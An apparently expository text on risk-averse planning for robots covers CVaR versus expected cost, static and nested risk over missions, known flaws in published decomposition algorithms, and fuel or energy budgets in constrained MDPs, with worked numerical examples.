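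Richard Pettigrew defends expected utility by arguing that it can capture these preferences after all, as Buchak (2020) reports in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. One way is to describe outcomes more finely, so that "nothing" and "nothing, after turning down a sure million" are different outcomes with different utilities. For a robot, that would mean a higher penalty for a collision when a safe route was open. An operator might well want that, since an investigator could treat such a collision as more blameworthy. However, if the theory allows every such distinction, it no longer rules out any preferences.

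James Joyce's reply bears more directly on CVaR. He attributes Allais's choices to loss aversion combined with a status quo that shifts with how the problem is presented, and he considers this combination irrational. CVaR is also loss aversion around a shifting reference point, but its reference point depends only on the probabilities and costs, so redescribing the same gamble cannot move it. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, agrees that Joyce's combination would be irrational but disputes that it explains everybody's choices. There is little evidence on this. In a 2003 study by Adam Oliver that used health outcomes instead of money, 14 of 38 people chose as Allais predicted, and only seven of them explained both choices. Two gave reasons like Buchak's, two like Joyce's, and three a blend.

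Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raise a difficulty for Buchak's theory that designers who use CVaR also face. Money is a gamble over what it will buy, and Buchak's theory, unlike expected utility theory, cannot replace a gamble inside a gamble with a single value. A collision is also a gamble, because its severity varies. Suppose that collisions happen on 10% of trips, and that half of them cost 20 and half cost 180. Entering the average cost of 100 adds 100 to CVaR at α = 0.05, while entering the two severities separately adds 180. Expected cost rises by 10 in both cases.

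Buchak accepts that her theory requires more facts but considers this an advantage, because those facts matter to the decision. She also argues that people in Allais's experiment take the sums of money at face value, and that a million mainly makes the worst outcomes less likely, which helps her theory fit their choices. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, list technical and philosophical problems with both answers. Whoever is right about Allais, a designer who moves from expected cost to CVaR has to describe the spread of damage instead of entering an average repair bill.

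### Two settings to tune

Majumdar and Pavone criticize designers for "cost function hacking", which means adjusting the costs until the robot behaves cautiously. They compare this practice with subjective expected utility theory, in which the probabilities are the agent's own, and point out that experiments contradict the theory because people dislike gambles whose odds they do not know. This evidence about people does not settle whether a robot should share the dislike, and some philosophers doubt that there is any good practical reason for it.

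The warning about tuning also applies to α. For a single rare collision, raising α from 0.05 to 0.1 has the same effect as cutting the collision penalty from 2,000 to 1,000. A designer who lowers α until the robot stops using the gap has tuned the risk measure to produce the behavior they wanted. Majumdar and Pavone's rules do not prevent this, because the risk measure satisfies them at every α.

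Setting each number from its own evidence, without looking at what the robot then does, gives better protection. Repair bills, lost missions and the collision rates that people at risk will accept are evidence for the penalty. Measured errors in the collision probability are evidence for α. Suppose a collision really costs 300 and the estimated probability may be too low by a factor of 2. The designer then uses a penalty of 300 and α = 0.5, which gives route A a cost of 26. A single penalty of 600 with plain expected cost gives the same result, and an ordinary solver handles it exactly. But if further testing shows that the estimated probability was right, a designer who kept the two numbers separate can raise α to 1 and leave the penalty at 300, while one who recorded only the 600 can't tell how much of it was an allowance for error in the probability.

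When the robot faces only one kind of collision, with a probability well below α, CVaR mainly adds this record, and a designer can keep it just as well by writing down the two factors of the 600. CVaR is more useful when losses range from lost minutes to a wreck and the operator cares about the worst totals. In that case, the objective should also give some weight to expected cost, so that the planner still responds to scrapes and to risks above α.

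## Carrying the risk measure over a whole mission

A robot that minimises CVaR makes a plan the night before and rejects it when it reaches the half-closed door. This can happen in any mission with more than one uncertain step, because there are two ways to apply a risk measure to a sequence of costs. *Static risk* applies it once, to the total cost of the mission. *Nested risk* applies it at every step, to the cost of the next step plus the risk already computed for everything after it.

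The two agree for expected cost, because an average of averages is the overall average. They also agree for the worst case. For CVaR with α strictly between 0 and 1, they can give different values and plans, and they need different algorithms.

### A plan rejected today and accepted tomorrow

Majumdar and Pavone show the problem with a small tree of outcomes and α = 2/3. Two futures are equally likely. In the first, the cost is 2 with probability 1/3 and −2 otherwise. In the second, the cost is always 0.

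Tomorrow the robot will know which of two equally likely futures it is in. In the first, the cost is 2 with probability 1/3 and −2 with probability 2/3. The worst two-thirds of outcomes contain equal shares of 2 and −2, so the CVaR, which is their average, is 0. In the second, the cost is always 0, so the CVaR is also 0. Today, the robot faces a cost of 2 with probability 1/6, 0 with probability 1/2 and −2 with probability 1/3. The worst two-thirds now contain all the 2s and 0s and none of the −2s, so the CVaR is (1/6 × 2)/(2/3) = 0.5. An operator who accepts a CVaR of at most 0 would reject the plan today but accept it tomorrow in either future.

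Time consistency rules this out. Take two streams of costs that are identical up to step k. If the first is no riskier than the second at step k, whatever has happened by then, it must also be no riskier at any earlier step. Nested risk meets this condition by construction:

ρ(Z₀, …, Z_N) = Z₀ + ρ(Z₁ + ρ(Z₂ + … + ρ(Z_N) … ))

In the tree, both inner CVaRs are 0, so the CVaR of those two values is also 0, and today's risk assessment agrees with tomorrow's. Majumdar and Pavone add that, under mild conditions, every time-consistent measure has this nested form.

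They also ask that a decision should not depend on events the robot knows can no longer happen. Static CVaR violates this at the door, because its plan to squeeze through depends on the nine days in ten when the door is open, even though the robot now knows that today is not one of them. At α = 0.05, nested CVaR gives 10 for waiting and 20 for squeezing through, both at the door and the night before, so the robot waits.

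### Ten steps of nested caution

Suppose a rover takes ten steps, each with an independent 5% chance of using one extra unit of fuel. The mean extra fuel use is 0.5 units. At α = 0.05, the static CVaR is about 2.25 units, the average extra fuel use in the worst 5% of missions. Nested CVaR treats the extra unit as certain at every step, so its value is 10 units. The probability of using that much extra fuel is about one in ten trillion.

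Neither measure is always larger, since nested CVaR is higher here and lower in the tree. Nested CVaR can multiply a probability by at most 1/α at each step, and so by at most 1/α^T over T steps. Its value therefore never exceeds the static CVaR at a tail fraction of α^T. For the rover's ten steps that fraction is about 10⁻¹³, which makes the bound practically the worst-case cost.

A designer could try to compensate with a milder α at each step. With α = 0.22, the rover's nested CVaR over ten steps is about 2.25, the same as its static CVaR at 0.05. Over 20 steps, the same α gives about 4.5, while static CVaR at 0.05 gives 3.4. The right α therefore depends on the mission's length, which the designer may not know.

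Nested CVaR also depends on how the designer divides the mission into steps. Suppose a collision on route A requires two events: a wheel slip with probability 10%, and then, after a slip, a crash with probability 10%. The collision probability is still 1%. At α = 0.6, the static CVaR of A is 21.7, so the planner prefers A to B's fixed cost of 22. Nested CVaR divides each 10% by 0.6, which raises the collision's weight to 2.8% and A's cost to 22.8, so the planner chooses B. At α = 0.05, nested CVaR treats the collision as certain and gives A a cost of 120, compared with 40 under static CVaR. A finer time step can therefore make a nested planner more cautious even if the route is unchanged.

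Static CVaR at 0.05 is the average cost of the worst 5% of missions. The nested value of 10 has no similarly plain meaning that an operator could check against a log of past runs. Majumdar and Pavone still recommend the nested form for sequential decisions, but leave open whether a risk measure can be both time-consistent and easy to interpret. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) argue against the nested form in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, because nested risk need not describe the tail of the total cost and nested policies are often too conservative.

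A designer can avoid the part of this dispute that concerns reporting by choosing a policy with nested risk, simulating it and quoting the static CVaR of the simulated totals. This does not remove the excess caution, which grows with the number of risky steps. Nested risk is easier to defend on a mission with few such steps, or for a robot that replans from scratch as it goes and whose later plans must be consistent with its earlier ones.

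### Nested risk changes one term

Andrzej Ruszczyński worked out the algorithm for nested risk in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009). It keeps Bellman's equation and puts a risk measure where the average over next cells used to be:

V(s) = minₐ { c(s,a) + γ · CVaR_α[V(s′)] }

Here CVaR applies to the random next cell s′. The paper calls suitable one-step measures *Markov risk measures*. They may depend on the current state, the transition probabilities and the values of the next states, but not on the path that led there. With that restriction, one fixed action per cell is again enough. Value iteration then runs as follows:

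1. Start with any guess for V, such as zero in every cell.
2. For each cell and action, list the possible next cells from the highest V to the lowest.
3. Go down the list, adding up probabilities until they reach α, and count only part of the last cell if its probability overshoots. Average V over this worst share.
4. Multiply the average by γ and add the cost of the step.
5. Give the cell the lowest result among its actions, and record that action.
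6. Go back to step 2 until no value changes by more than a chosen tolerance.

Suppose an action leads to cells with values 10, 12 and 60, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. Step 3 uses all of the probability of the 60 and half of the probability of the 12, which gives (0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 12)/0.2 = 36. The ordinary average is 15.4.

In the earlier choice between east and north, the risk-neutral planner went east because the expected cost was 9.3, compared with 9.6 for north. At α = 0.2, the worst 20% of outcomes from going east all lie in the cell beside the rock, so the cost of going east is 2 + 0.95 × 14 = 15.3 and the planner goes north. It would go north at any α below 0.9.

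The sweeps converge as fast as before. If two guesses for V differ by at most some amount in every cell, their CVaRs also differ by at most that amount, so each sweep still multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The extra work is sorting each action's possible next cells, and a rover on a grid has only a few.

Ruszczyński's paper also develops policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it. Under expected cost, evaluating a policy means solving linear equations. Under CVaR, the unknown values determine which cells fall in the worst share, so the equations have kinks. The paper solves them with a version of Newton's method.

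Without discounting, nested risk can be infinite on a mission that nearly always ends quickly. Suppose a robot is trying to dock, and each attempt costs 1 and fails 10% of the time. The robot needs 1.1 attempts on average, and the static CVaR of the total cost at α = 0.05 is 2.2. At the same α, nested CVaR treats the 10% chance of failure as certain at every attempt, so the value must satisfy V = 1 + V, which has no finite solution. At α = 0.2, failure gets a probability of 50%, and V = 1 + 0.5V gives V = 2.

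Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2012), in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, call a system *risk-transient* if its risk stays finite over an unlimited horizon, and derive conditions for this. In the docking example, the condition is that the chance of failure is below α. Discounting makes the value finite but doesn't fix the underlying problem. At γ = 0.95 and α = 0.05, the value is 20, the discounted cost of failing forever.

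### Static risk needs the cost so far

Suppose a robot must drive two legs. The first goes through a gap with the same odds as route A, and on the second the robot can take either A or B. A collision adds 100 for repairs but does not end the mission. At α = 0.05, always taking A on the second leg gives a static CVaR of 80, and always taking B gives 62.

A third policy has a static CVaR of 61.8. It takes route A if the robot collided on the first leg and route B otherwise. After a collision, the run is certain to be among the worst 5%. CVaR is the average over those runs, so route A is better because its average cost is lower. The best static plan therefore has the robot drive less carefully after a crash. The nested planner takes B in both cases. Its static CVaR is only 0.2 higher, and its plan may be easier to explain to an operator.

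The static plan depends on something that the robot's position does not show, namely how much the mission has cost so far. In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed that adding such information to the state turns the problem into an ordinary MDP. Their method builds on the formula for CVaR with an owner's reserve z:

min over policies and z of { z + (1/α) · E[max(Z − z, 0)] }

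Both operations are minimisations, so the planner can do them in either order. Fixing z leaves an expected-cost problem, as before, and here its only cost is the overspending at the end. The steps are:

1. Extend the state from s to (s, x), where x is what remains of the reserve. It starts at z, and a step that costs c changes it to (x − c)/γ. The division by γ restates the remainder in the units of the next step.
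2. At the end of the mission, charge max(−x, 0).
3. Work backwards with the ordinary Bellman equation, W(s,x) = minₐ γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) W(s′, (x − c)/γ).
4. For each possible starting reserve z, compute z + W(s₀,z)/α, and keep the lowest total.

For the two legs, without discounting, the search gives:

| Reserve z | Second leg after a clean first leg | Second leg after a collision | Expected overspending | Total at α = 0.05 |
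|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | A | 2.00 | 80.0 |
| 41 | A | A | 1.98 | 80.6 |
| 42 | B | A | 0.99 | 61.8 |
| 45 | B | A | 0.96 | 64.2 |

The total falls to 80 at a reserve of 40, rises, and then drops to its minimum at 42. A search that starts low and stops when the total begins to rise would choose the wrong policy, so the planner has to scan the whole range. But it can use one table of W for every tail fraction, because α enters only in the last step. At α = 1, for instance, the lowest total is 42, and the robot takes A whatever happened on the first leg.

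A robot that remembers its reserve also avoids the reversal at the door, because a plan that minimises expected cost at the start remains the best plan later.

In *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Carpin, Chow and Pavone adapted the approach to undiscounted missions that end at an unknown time, which they consider the right model for most robot tasks. They stop every run after a fixed number of steps, round the running cost to a grid, and solve one linear program for each candidate threshold. They know of no efficient way to find the best threshold directly. Their error bound shrinks geometrically as the time limit grows, but it assumes that every step has a positive cost and that the goal stays reachable under every choice of actions. A map without wheel slip would break the second assumption, because a robot could shuttle between two cells forever.

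They tested the method on a robot that has to cross a building by a deadline. Moving faster between two points raises the chance of a failed move, which uses up time without any progress. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the risk-neutral policy took 15 time units or more on 61 runs, and the policy optimized for the worst 5% of outcomes did so on fewer than 30. The difference is well beyond sampling noise, but the simulator matched the planner's model exactly. The risk-neutral policy had the lower average time. The linear program also produces the full distribution of the completion time, so a designer can see the chance of meeting any other deadline.

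The extra variable makes the problem larger. On the rover grid, a step costs at most 10 and γ is 0.95, so a reserve of 200 can never run out. Once the reserve is gone, the planner simply minimises expected cost. The reserve therefore only needs to range from 0 to 200, and with levels one unit apart, the 400 cells become about 80,000 states.

Muni and colleagues identify a less obvious fault in Bäuerle and Ott's equation that appears when the mission has no fixed end. The equation in step 3 has no cost term, so W = 0 everywhere satisfies it, and an iterative solver that starts from zero stays there. Bäuerle and Ott's convergence result holds only for a narrow class of unbounded functions, and it is hard to keep a neural network within that class. A learning algorithm also gets no signal until the end of the run.

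Muni and colleagues' remedy is to charge each step for the overspending that it adds:

max(c − x, 0) − max(−x, 0)

With a reserve of 42, a clean first leg adds nothing, while a collision on that leg immediately adds 78. These amounts sum to the same total as before. The new equation converges from any bounded starting guess, and one run covers every α. Rounding the reserve up and rounding it down give bounds on either side of the exact answer.

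A similar search works for VaR. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, fix a target for the total, find the policy least likely to miss it, and then adjust the target until the probability of missing it matches the chosen level. Finding the policy again requires adding only the distance left to the target to the state. They prove that the procedure reaches the global optimum, so it suits a robot with a deadline and a limit on the chance of missing it.

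### Carrying the tail fraction instead

A third method lets α change along the way instead of tracking the running cost or keeping α fixed at every step. In the tree with α = 2/3, today's CVaR of 0.5 is the highest expected cost an adversary can produce when allowed to multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1.5. The adversary halves the chance of the first future, to 1/4, and then triples the chance of a cost of 2 within it, from 1/3 to 1.

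In the first future, this is CVaR at a tail fraction of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and its value is 2. In the second future, the tail fraction is 2/3 × 3/2 = 1, and the CVaR is 0. Weighting the two CVaRs by the adversary's probabilities gives 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0 = 0.5, the static CVaR.

Chow and colleagues turned this decomposition, which Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler had derived for a fixed policy, into a planning algorithm. The state becomes (s, y), where y is the current tail fraction, and the equation is

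V(s,y) = minₐ { c(s,a) + γ · max over ξ of Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) ξ(s′) V(s′, y·ξ(s′)) }

The multipliers ξ(s′) lie between 0 and 1/y and average to 1. The algorithm stores V for a grid of tail fractions y and interpolates between them. The method is attractive because y stays between 0 and 1, whereas a running cost can grow without limit. One table also seems to give the best policy for every starting α. Chow and colleagues published a proof of this, and many later papers relied on it.

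Hau and colleagues found a counterexample with a single decision. Their figures are rewards, converted here to costs with 100 added to each so that none is negative. The mission starts in one of two situations with equal probability. The second situation costs 90. In the first, the robot chooses between a safe option that costs 100 and a gamble that costs 150 with probability 40% and nothing otherwise. The tail fraction is 0.5.

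If the robot takes the safe option, the worst half of missions are those that start in the first situation, and the CVaR is 100. If it gambles, 20% of missions cost 150, 50% cost 90 and 30% cost nothing. The worst half then averages (0.2 × 150 + 0.3 × 90)/0.5 = 114. Randomising between the options gives a CVaR between 100 and 114, so the lowest possible CVaR is 100.

The algorithm gets a different answer. It considers each weight that the adversary could put on the first situation, works out the tail fraction there, and lets the planner pick the better option at that tail fraction:

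| Weight on the first situation | Tail fraction there | Safe option | Gamble | Planner's choice | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 100 | 120 | safe | 95 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 100 | 100 | tie | 96 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 100 | 75 | gamble | 78 |
| 100% | 1 | 100 | 60 | gamble | 60 |

The adversary's best row is the second, so the algorithm reports 96, a value that no policy can reach. (In Hau and colleagues' rewards, the true optimum is 0 and the algorithm reports 4.)

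The algorithm errs by letting the planner choose after the adversary. If the robot has committed to the safe option, the adversary puts all the weight on the first situation, and the value is 100. In the table, the planner responds to that move by switching to the gamble. The algorithm swaps a minimum over policies with a maximum over the adversary's weights, and here the order changes the result. The reserve method swaps two minimums, which never changes the result, and Hau and colleagues confirm that their finding does not affect it.

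A finer grid of tail fractions does not help, because the table above involves no rounding. The two options tie at a tail fraction of 0.6. If a rounding error makes the algorithm choose the gamble, the robot's CVaR is 114 instead of the 96 the algorithm calculated.

The recursion gives the exact CVaR for a policy chosen in advance, whose actions do not depend on y, so a designer can still use it to evaluate a given policy. Hau and colleagues also examined the corresponding recursion for EVaR, published by Ni and Lai in 2022, and found it wrong even for evaluation. Their corrected version evaluates a policy correctly but also fails when the planner has to choose one. For VaR, a similar decomposition works for both evaluating and choosing a policy, because the planner and the decomposition optimise in the same direction.

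The counterexample affects several papers that build on Chow and colleagues' result, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* extended the method to uncertainty about the model. The crash counts that Chow and colleagues measured on maps with moved obstacles remain valid because they came from running the policy, but the claim that the policy was the best one available at its α no longer holds.

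Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain the failure more generally. The algorithm's policy chooses its action based on y, but the true worst case for the resulting behaviour may need a value of y at which the policy would have acted differently. In the example, the worst case for the safe option needs a tail fraction of 1 in the first situation, where the algorithm's policy gambles. The recursion therefore leaves out that worst case, and its reported value is too favourable. Godbout and Durand prove that the true CVaR of the policy is always at least as bad as the algorithm reports. Anyone who still uses the method should simulate the policy it returns and compute the CVaR from those runs.

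They also show that no algorithm of this kind can deliver the promised single policy for every α. In another small mission, the robot has three options in one state. The second is best for α below 0.375, the third for α from there up to 0.6875, and the first above that. The best policies for starting values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach that state with y = 0.5. A table that stores one action for that state and y can therefore be right for only one of the three. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each α that matters.

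Other recent work still applies the risk measure to the total cost. Muni and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Kim and Min that learns the value in the tail and the probability of ending up there, and recovers a step-by-step equation for static CVaR from them. The method needs two function approximators and works only for missions of fixed length.

They also repeat a warning from Lim and Malik (2022) about distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the whole distribution of the total reward instead of its average. Some of these methods pick the action with the best CVaR in each state, and Lim and Malik showed that the resulting policy may be optimal for neither static nor nested risk. Static risk depends on the cost already accumulated in the run, which these methods ignore when they apply the original α afresh in each state. The distributions they learn also do not contain the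 repeated CVaR of nested planning.

### Hidden states and controllers with a small memory

If the robot cannot observe its state directly, nested planning can use beliefs in place of states. *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* writes the Bellman equation in this form, with a coherent risk measure over the next belief. The paper also points out that finding the optimal policy is undecidable in general, which means no algorithm can solve every instance.

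The belief equation can underweight rare collisions. It still averages the current step's cost over the belief, so a small chance of a hidden rock adds as little as it does under expected cost. CVaR applies to the next belief, so it accounts for a collision only if the robot observes that one has happened. A designer can avoid the averaging by making collisions observable and adding their cost on arrival at the next belief.

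The paper replaces the unlimited memory of an optimal policy with a *finite-state controller*. The controller has a few memory states, and for each memory state and observation, a table gives the joint probability of each action and next memory state. The true state of the world and the memory state together form a Markov chain. A grid of 100 cells and a controller with two memory states give 200 combined states, and the planner can compute the nested CVaR of each by convex optimisation.

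The algorithm improves one memory state at a time, using a second convex program to search for new probabilities that lower the risk in every cell. When no memory state can be improved, it looks one step ahead from the beliefs at which it got stuck. If a different action would lower the risk there, it adds a memory state that takes that action, up to a limit set by the designer. The result is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk, and it may be a local optimum.

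In the paper's test, a rover crossed a 10-by-10 grid with 15 obstacles, using a sensor that reported only whether there was an obstacle in the next cell on its path. After planning, the researchers shifted obstacles and the goal by one cell with probability 0.2. They then tested two controllers, each with two memory states, on 100 altered maps. The nearly risk-neutral controller, planned at α = 0.9, failed on 43 maps. The one planned at α = 0.1 failed on 3 and took longer routes. As in the similar test by Chow and colleagues, the planning model did not include the shifts, so the risk measure did not guarantee this difference in failures.

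## Adding a fuel or energy budget

The routes in the example have differed only in cost, and the robot could always take a detour. Now suppose it carries a tank of 25 units of fuel. Route A burns 20. Route B burns 22 on 90% of trips and 32 on the other 10%, when the ground is soft. A new route, C, costs 24, burns 24 and has a 0.2% chance of the usual collision, so its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 24 + 0.002 × 100/0.05 = 28. To keep the earlier figures, assume that the extra fuel on soft ground doesn't raise B's cost of 22. The extra fuel matters only because the tank may not hold enough for the trip.

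| Route | Cost without a collision | Collision probability | CVaR of cost, α = 0.05 | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1% | 40 | 20 |
| B | 22 | 0 | 22 | 22, or 32 one time in ten |
| C | 24 | 0.2% | 28 | 24 |

B burns 23 units on average, so all three routes meet a limit of 25 on expected fuel. A planner that minimises the CVaR of cost then takes B and runs out of fuel on one trip in ten. If the limit instead applies to the CVaR of fuel at α = 0.2, B exceeds it, because half of the worst fifth of its trips burn 32 units and the other half burn 22, an average of 27, so the planner takes C.

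With a tank of 21, only A meets either limit. The cautious planner, which previously took a detour, now drives through the gap, with a collision probability five times that of C.

| Tank | Routes within the CVaR limit on fuel | Cautious choice | Collision probability | CVaR of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 or more | A, B, C | B | 0 | 22 |
| 24 to just under 27 | A, C | C | 0.2% | 28 |
| 20 to just under 24 | A | A | 1% | 40 |
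| under 20 | none | none | | |

A cautious planner takes longer routes to avoid hazards, but a tight fuel budget can force it back through them. A risk-neutral planner takes route A regardless of the fuel limit, so a limit that has no effect in tests with expected cost can bind once the planner is made risk-averse. The table is also useful for choosing a tank size. Increasing the fuel from 21 to 24 units reduces the CVaR of cost from 40 to 28.

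Minimising fuel under a limit on risk, instead of the reverse, prevents the retreat into the gap. If the plan needs more fuel than the tank holds, the mission does not start. With a limit of 30 on the CVaR of cost and a tank of 21, neither B nor C fits, so the operator learns that the robot needs more fuel. Puthumanaillam, Penumarti and colleagues (2025), in *Belief-Conditioned One-Step Diffusion*, used this arrangement on a small boat that switches its sensors on and off. The boat uses as little sensing energy as it can while keeping its forecast position error under 2 metres. On a lake, it reached 97.9% of its goals with 42% of the energy of a boat with every sensor on. It collided on 0.9% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for the boat with every sensor on.

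The forecast in that system is a CVaR over the waypoints of the next stretch of path, so it describes the worst part of one path, not the worst missions. When Puthumanaillam and colleagues replaced it with the average over the waypoints, the boat used 60% of the always-on energy, broke the error limit 9.1% of the time instead of 0.5%, and collided on 12.4% of attempts.

### Expected, probable, tail and certain limits

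An MDP with a limit on a second running total is a *constrained MDP*. Eitan Altman worked out the theory in a 1999 book, and it remains the standard model, according to Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. Altman's limit applies to the expected total. Other limits require a different tank for the same route:

| Limit on fuel | Smallest tank for A | for B | for C | Cautious choice with a tank of 25 |
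|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected fuel | 20 | 23 | 24 | B |
| At most a 5% chance of running dry | 20 | 32 | 24 | C |
| CVaR of fuel, α = 0.2 | 20 | 27 | 24 | C |
| Every possible run | 20 | 32 | 24 | C |

A limit on expected fuel suits a quantity that averages out, such as a fleet's electricity bill. *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a child-sized humanoid to walk under a limit on its expected energy use, and lowered the limit step by step to find an efficient gait. On the real robot, this gait used about 2.3 times less energy than ordinary reinforcement learning with hand-shaped rewards, and about 6 times less than model predictive control, which replans a short stretch of movement at every step. Limiting the average is sensible here because nothing breaks if one walk goes over the limit.

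For a single tank, the same limit can give absurd plans. Suppose the tank holds 21 units and a collision penalty of 2,000 gives routes A, B and C expected costs of 40, 22 and 28. Only A meets the limit by itself. Under Altman's model, the optimal policy picks A two times in three and B one time in three, which burns 21 units on average and has an expected cost of 34. On about one trip in three, the robot therefore sets out with 21 units on a route that needs at least 22. A single constraint is enough to make the optimal policy randomised here, although Kushwaha and colleagues connect randomised policies with problems that have several constraints.

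A limit on the probability of running out of fuel seems natural, since a robot that is one unit short is as stranded as one that is ten short. The survey fits this limit into Altman's model by counting 1 when the robot enters a failure state and limiting the expected total. With discounting, that total no longer equals the probability of failure. At γ = 0.95, a 10% chance of running out at step 50 counts as 0.8% and would pass a 1% limit.

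A CVaR limit guarantees only that the chance of running out of fuel is at most α. If soft ground raised B's consumption to 27 instead of 32, its CVaR at α = 0.2 would be 24.5. B would meet the limit of 25 but still strand the robot one time in ten, because the spare fuel on ordinary trips offsets the shortfall on the others. For a tank, a designer should set α near the chance of stranding that the operator accepts. At α = 0.05, B's CVaR is 27, which exceeds the limit.

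The strictest limit applies to every possible run. *Consumption MDPs* impose this limit on a robot that has a fixed tank capacity and refills in certain *reload states*. *Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty* (Yin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends them to uncertainty without known odds. In its example, a delivery vehicle moves among 16 warehouses, one of which has a charger. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise falls one warehouse short. A human operator may also redirect the vehicle, and the model assigns no probability to this. A strategy is feasible only if no possible run uses more than the capacity between two reloads, whatever the operator does. Among the feasible strategies, the planner looks for the one with the highest guaranteed probability of finishing the delivery.

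The tank only has to hold enough fuel to reach the next reload, so a charger can make up for a small tank. Suppose each half of route B burns 11 units, or 21 for the first half if the ground is soft, and there is a charger at the halfway point. A tank of 21 units is now enough for B on every run, and the planner no longer needs A. The stop is worth making if it adds less than 18 to the cost, the difference between the CVaRs of A and B.

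A fuel limit can hold with certainty only if there is a bound on how much fuel each run can use. The rover on the grid can slip at every move, so for any tank size there is a tiny chance that it wanders until the tank is empty. Yin and colleagues let a strategy stop the robot, which satisfies the limit but leaves the task unfinished. For most missions, a very small limit on the probability of running out of fuel is more useful than a guarantee that requires stopping the rover early.

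### Remaining fuel belongs in the state

Suppose route B has no charger, with the soft ground in its first half and a tank of 25. Halfway along, the gauge reads 14 on an ordinary trip and 4 after soft ground. A shortcut from the halfway point needs only 4 units and has a 2% chance of collision. It takes as long as the normal second half, so the cost stays at 22.

A policy that depends only on position must act the same way in both cases. If it always takes the normal road, the robot runs out of fuel one time in ten. If it always takes the shortcut, the CVaR of cost is 62. The planner would reject B and choose C, whose CVaR is 28. A policy that also depends on the fuel gauge takes the shortcut only when 4 units are left. With this policy, the robot never runs out of fuel, the collision probability is 0.1 × 2% = 0.2%, and the CVaR is 26.

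Planning this way extends the state from the cell s to the pair (s, f), where f is the remaining fuel. A move that burns d changes f to f − d, a charger resets f to the capacity, and a move that needs more than f leads to a stranded state that the robot never leaves. Yin and colleagues call this unrolling the model, and they remove parts of the model first to save time. For the rover, with 400 cells and a tank of 100 units burned 2 at a time, there are 51 fuel levels and 20,400 states, which value iteration handles easily. The resulting problem has no constraint, so the designer only has to set the cost of being stranded. An infinite cost reproduces the certain limit.

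Altman's policies do not track remaining fuel, because a limit on expected fuel use does not require it. Under that limit, a run that burns too much is acceptable if others burn less, and the best policy can depend on the cell alone. Planners that apply a risk measure to the budget make the same simplification, but it is harder to defend there, because two rovers in the same cell make the same move even if one has a full tank and the other is almost empty.

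### Discounted fuel is not fuel

Most constrained planners discount the budget along with the cost. A robot that burns 2 units per step for 50 steps uses 100 units, but its discounted total at γ = 0.95 is

2 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰)/0.05 = 36.9.

After 100 steps the robot has burned 200 units of fuel, and the discounted total is 39.8. That total stays below 40 however long the robot drives, so a limit of 40 or more allows any amount of fuel.

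Ahmadi and colleagues set fuel budgets of 50, 10, 200 and 600 for their four grids, with 2 units of fuel per move and γ = 0.95. Discounted fuel use therefore cannot exceed 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40, so the budgets of 50, 200 and 600 cannot restrict anything. The budget of 10 allows five moves.

Discounting also gives the planner a reason to postpone climbs until the tank is nearly empty, because a climb that burns 10 units counts as 10 at the start of a mission but as 0.8 at step 50. A designer who has to use a discounted limit can convert the tank's capacity into one for a single known mission length, such as 36.9 for 50 steps. But the conversion is fragile, since a limit only 8% higher would allow twice the fuel.

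A related error can occur in linear programs for constrained MDPs. The variables x(s,a) are discounted visit frequencies, which Kushwaha and colleagues scale to add up to 1. The sum Σ x(s,a) d(s,a) is then 1 − γ times the discounted fuel, but they compare it with the full budget. At γ = 0.95, this makes the limit 20 times too loose unless the designer first multiplies the budget by 0.05.

### A price for fuel

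Ahmadi and colleagues apply a coherent risk measure to both the cost and the fuel. They seek a policy π that minimises ρ(c) subject to ρ(d) ≤ β, where ρ(c) is the nested risk of the discounted stream of costs, ρ(d) is the same measure applied to the fuel, and β is the fuel budget.

Their first step is a *Lagrangian*, which replaces the limit with a charge:

L(π,λ) = ρ(c) + λ (ρ(d) − β).

The multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the *fuel price*, in units of cost per unit of fuel. If a policy breaks the budget, an opponent who sets the price can make L as large as they like. If the policy keeps to the budget, the opponent's best price is zero and L equals the cost. Minimising over policies against the worst price therefore gives the original problem, whose value we call J. Three further steps make it solvable:

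J = min over π, max over λ { ρ(c) + ρ(λd) − λβ }   (positive homogeneity)

 ≥ min over π, max over λ { ρ(c + λd) − λβ }   (subadditivity)

 ≥ max over λ, min over π { ρ(c + λd) − λβ }   (exchanging the order).

The last step lowers the value or leaves it unchanged because the policy is now chosen after λ is fixed. The step is useful because the inner problem has no constraint for a fixed λ. It is nested risk minimisation with step cost c + λd, and a policy with one fixed action per cell solves it.

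As with the linear program for expected cost, the best values V(s) are the largest numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities. Ahmadi and colleagues maximise

Σₛ κ₀(s) V(s) − λβ

over V and λ ≥ 0, where κ₀(s) is the probability of starting in cell s, subject to the *risk Bellman inequality*

V(s) ≤ c(s,a) + λ d(s,a) + γ ρ[V(s′)]   for every s and a.

The result is a lower bound on J. In each cell, the policy takes the action with the smallest right-hand side at the best Lagrange multiplier. If ρ is the expected cost, both inequalities in the derivation become equalities, the program becomes linear, and the bound is exact for policies that may randomise.

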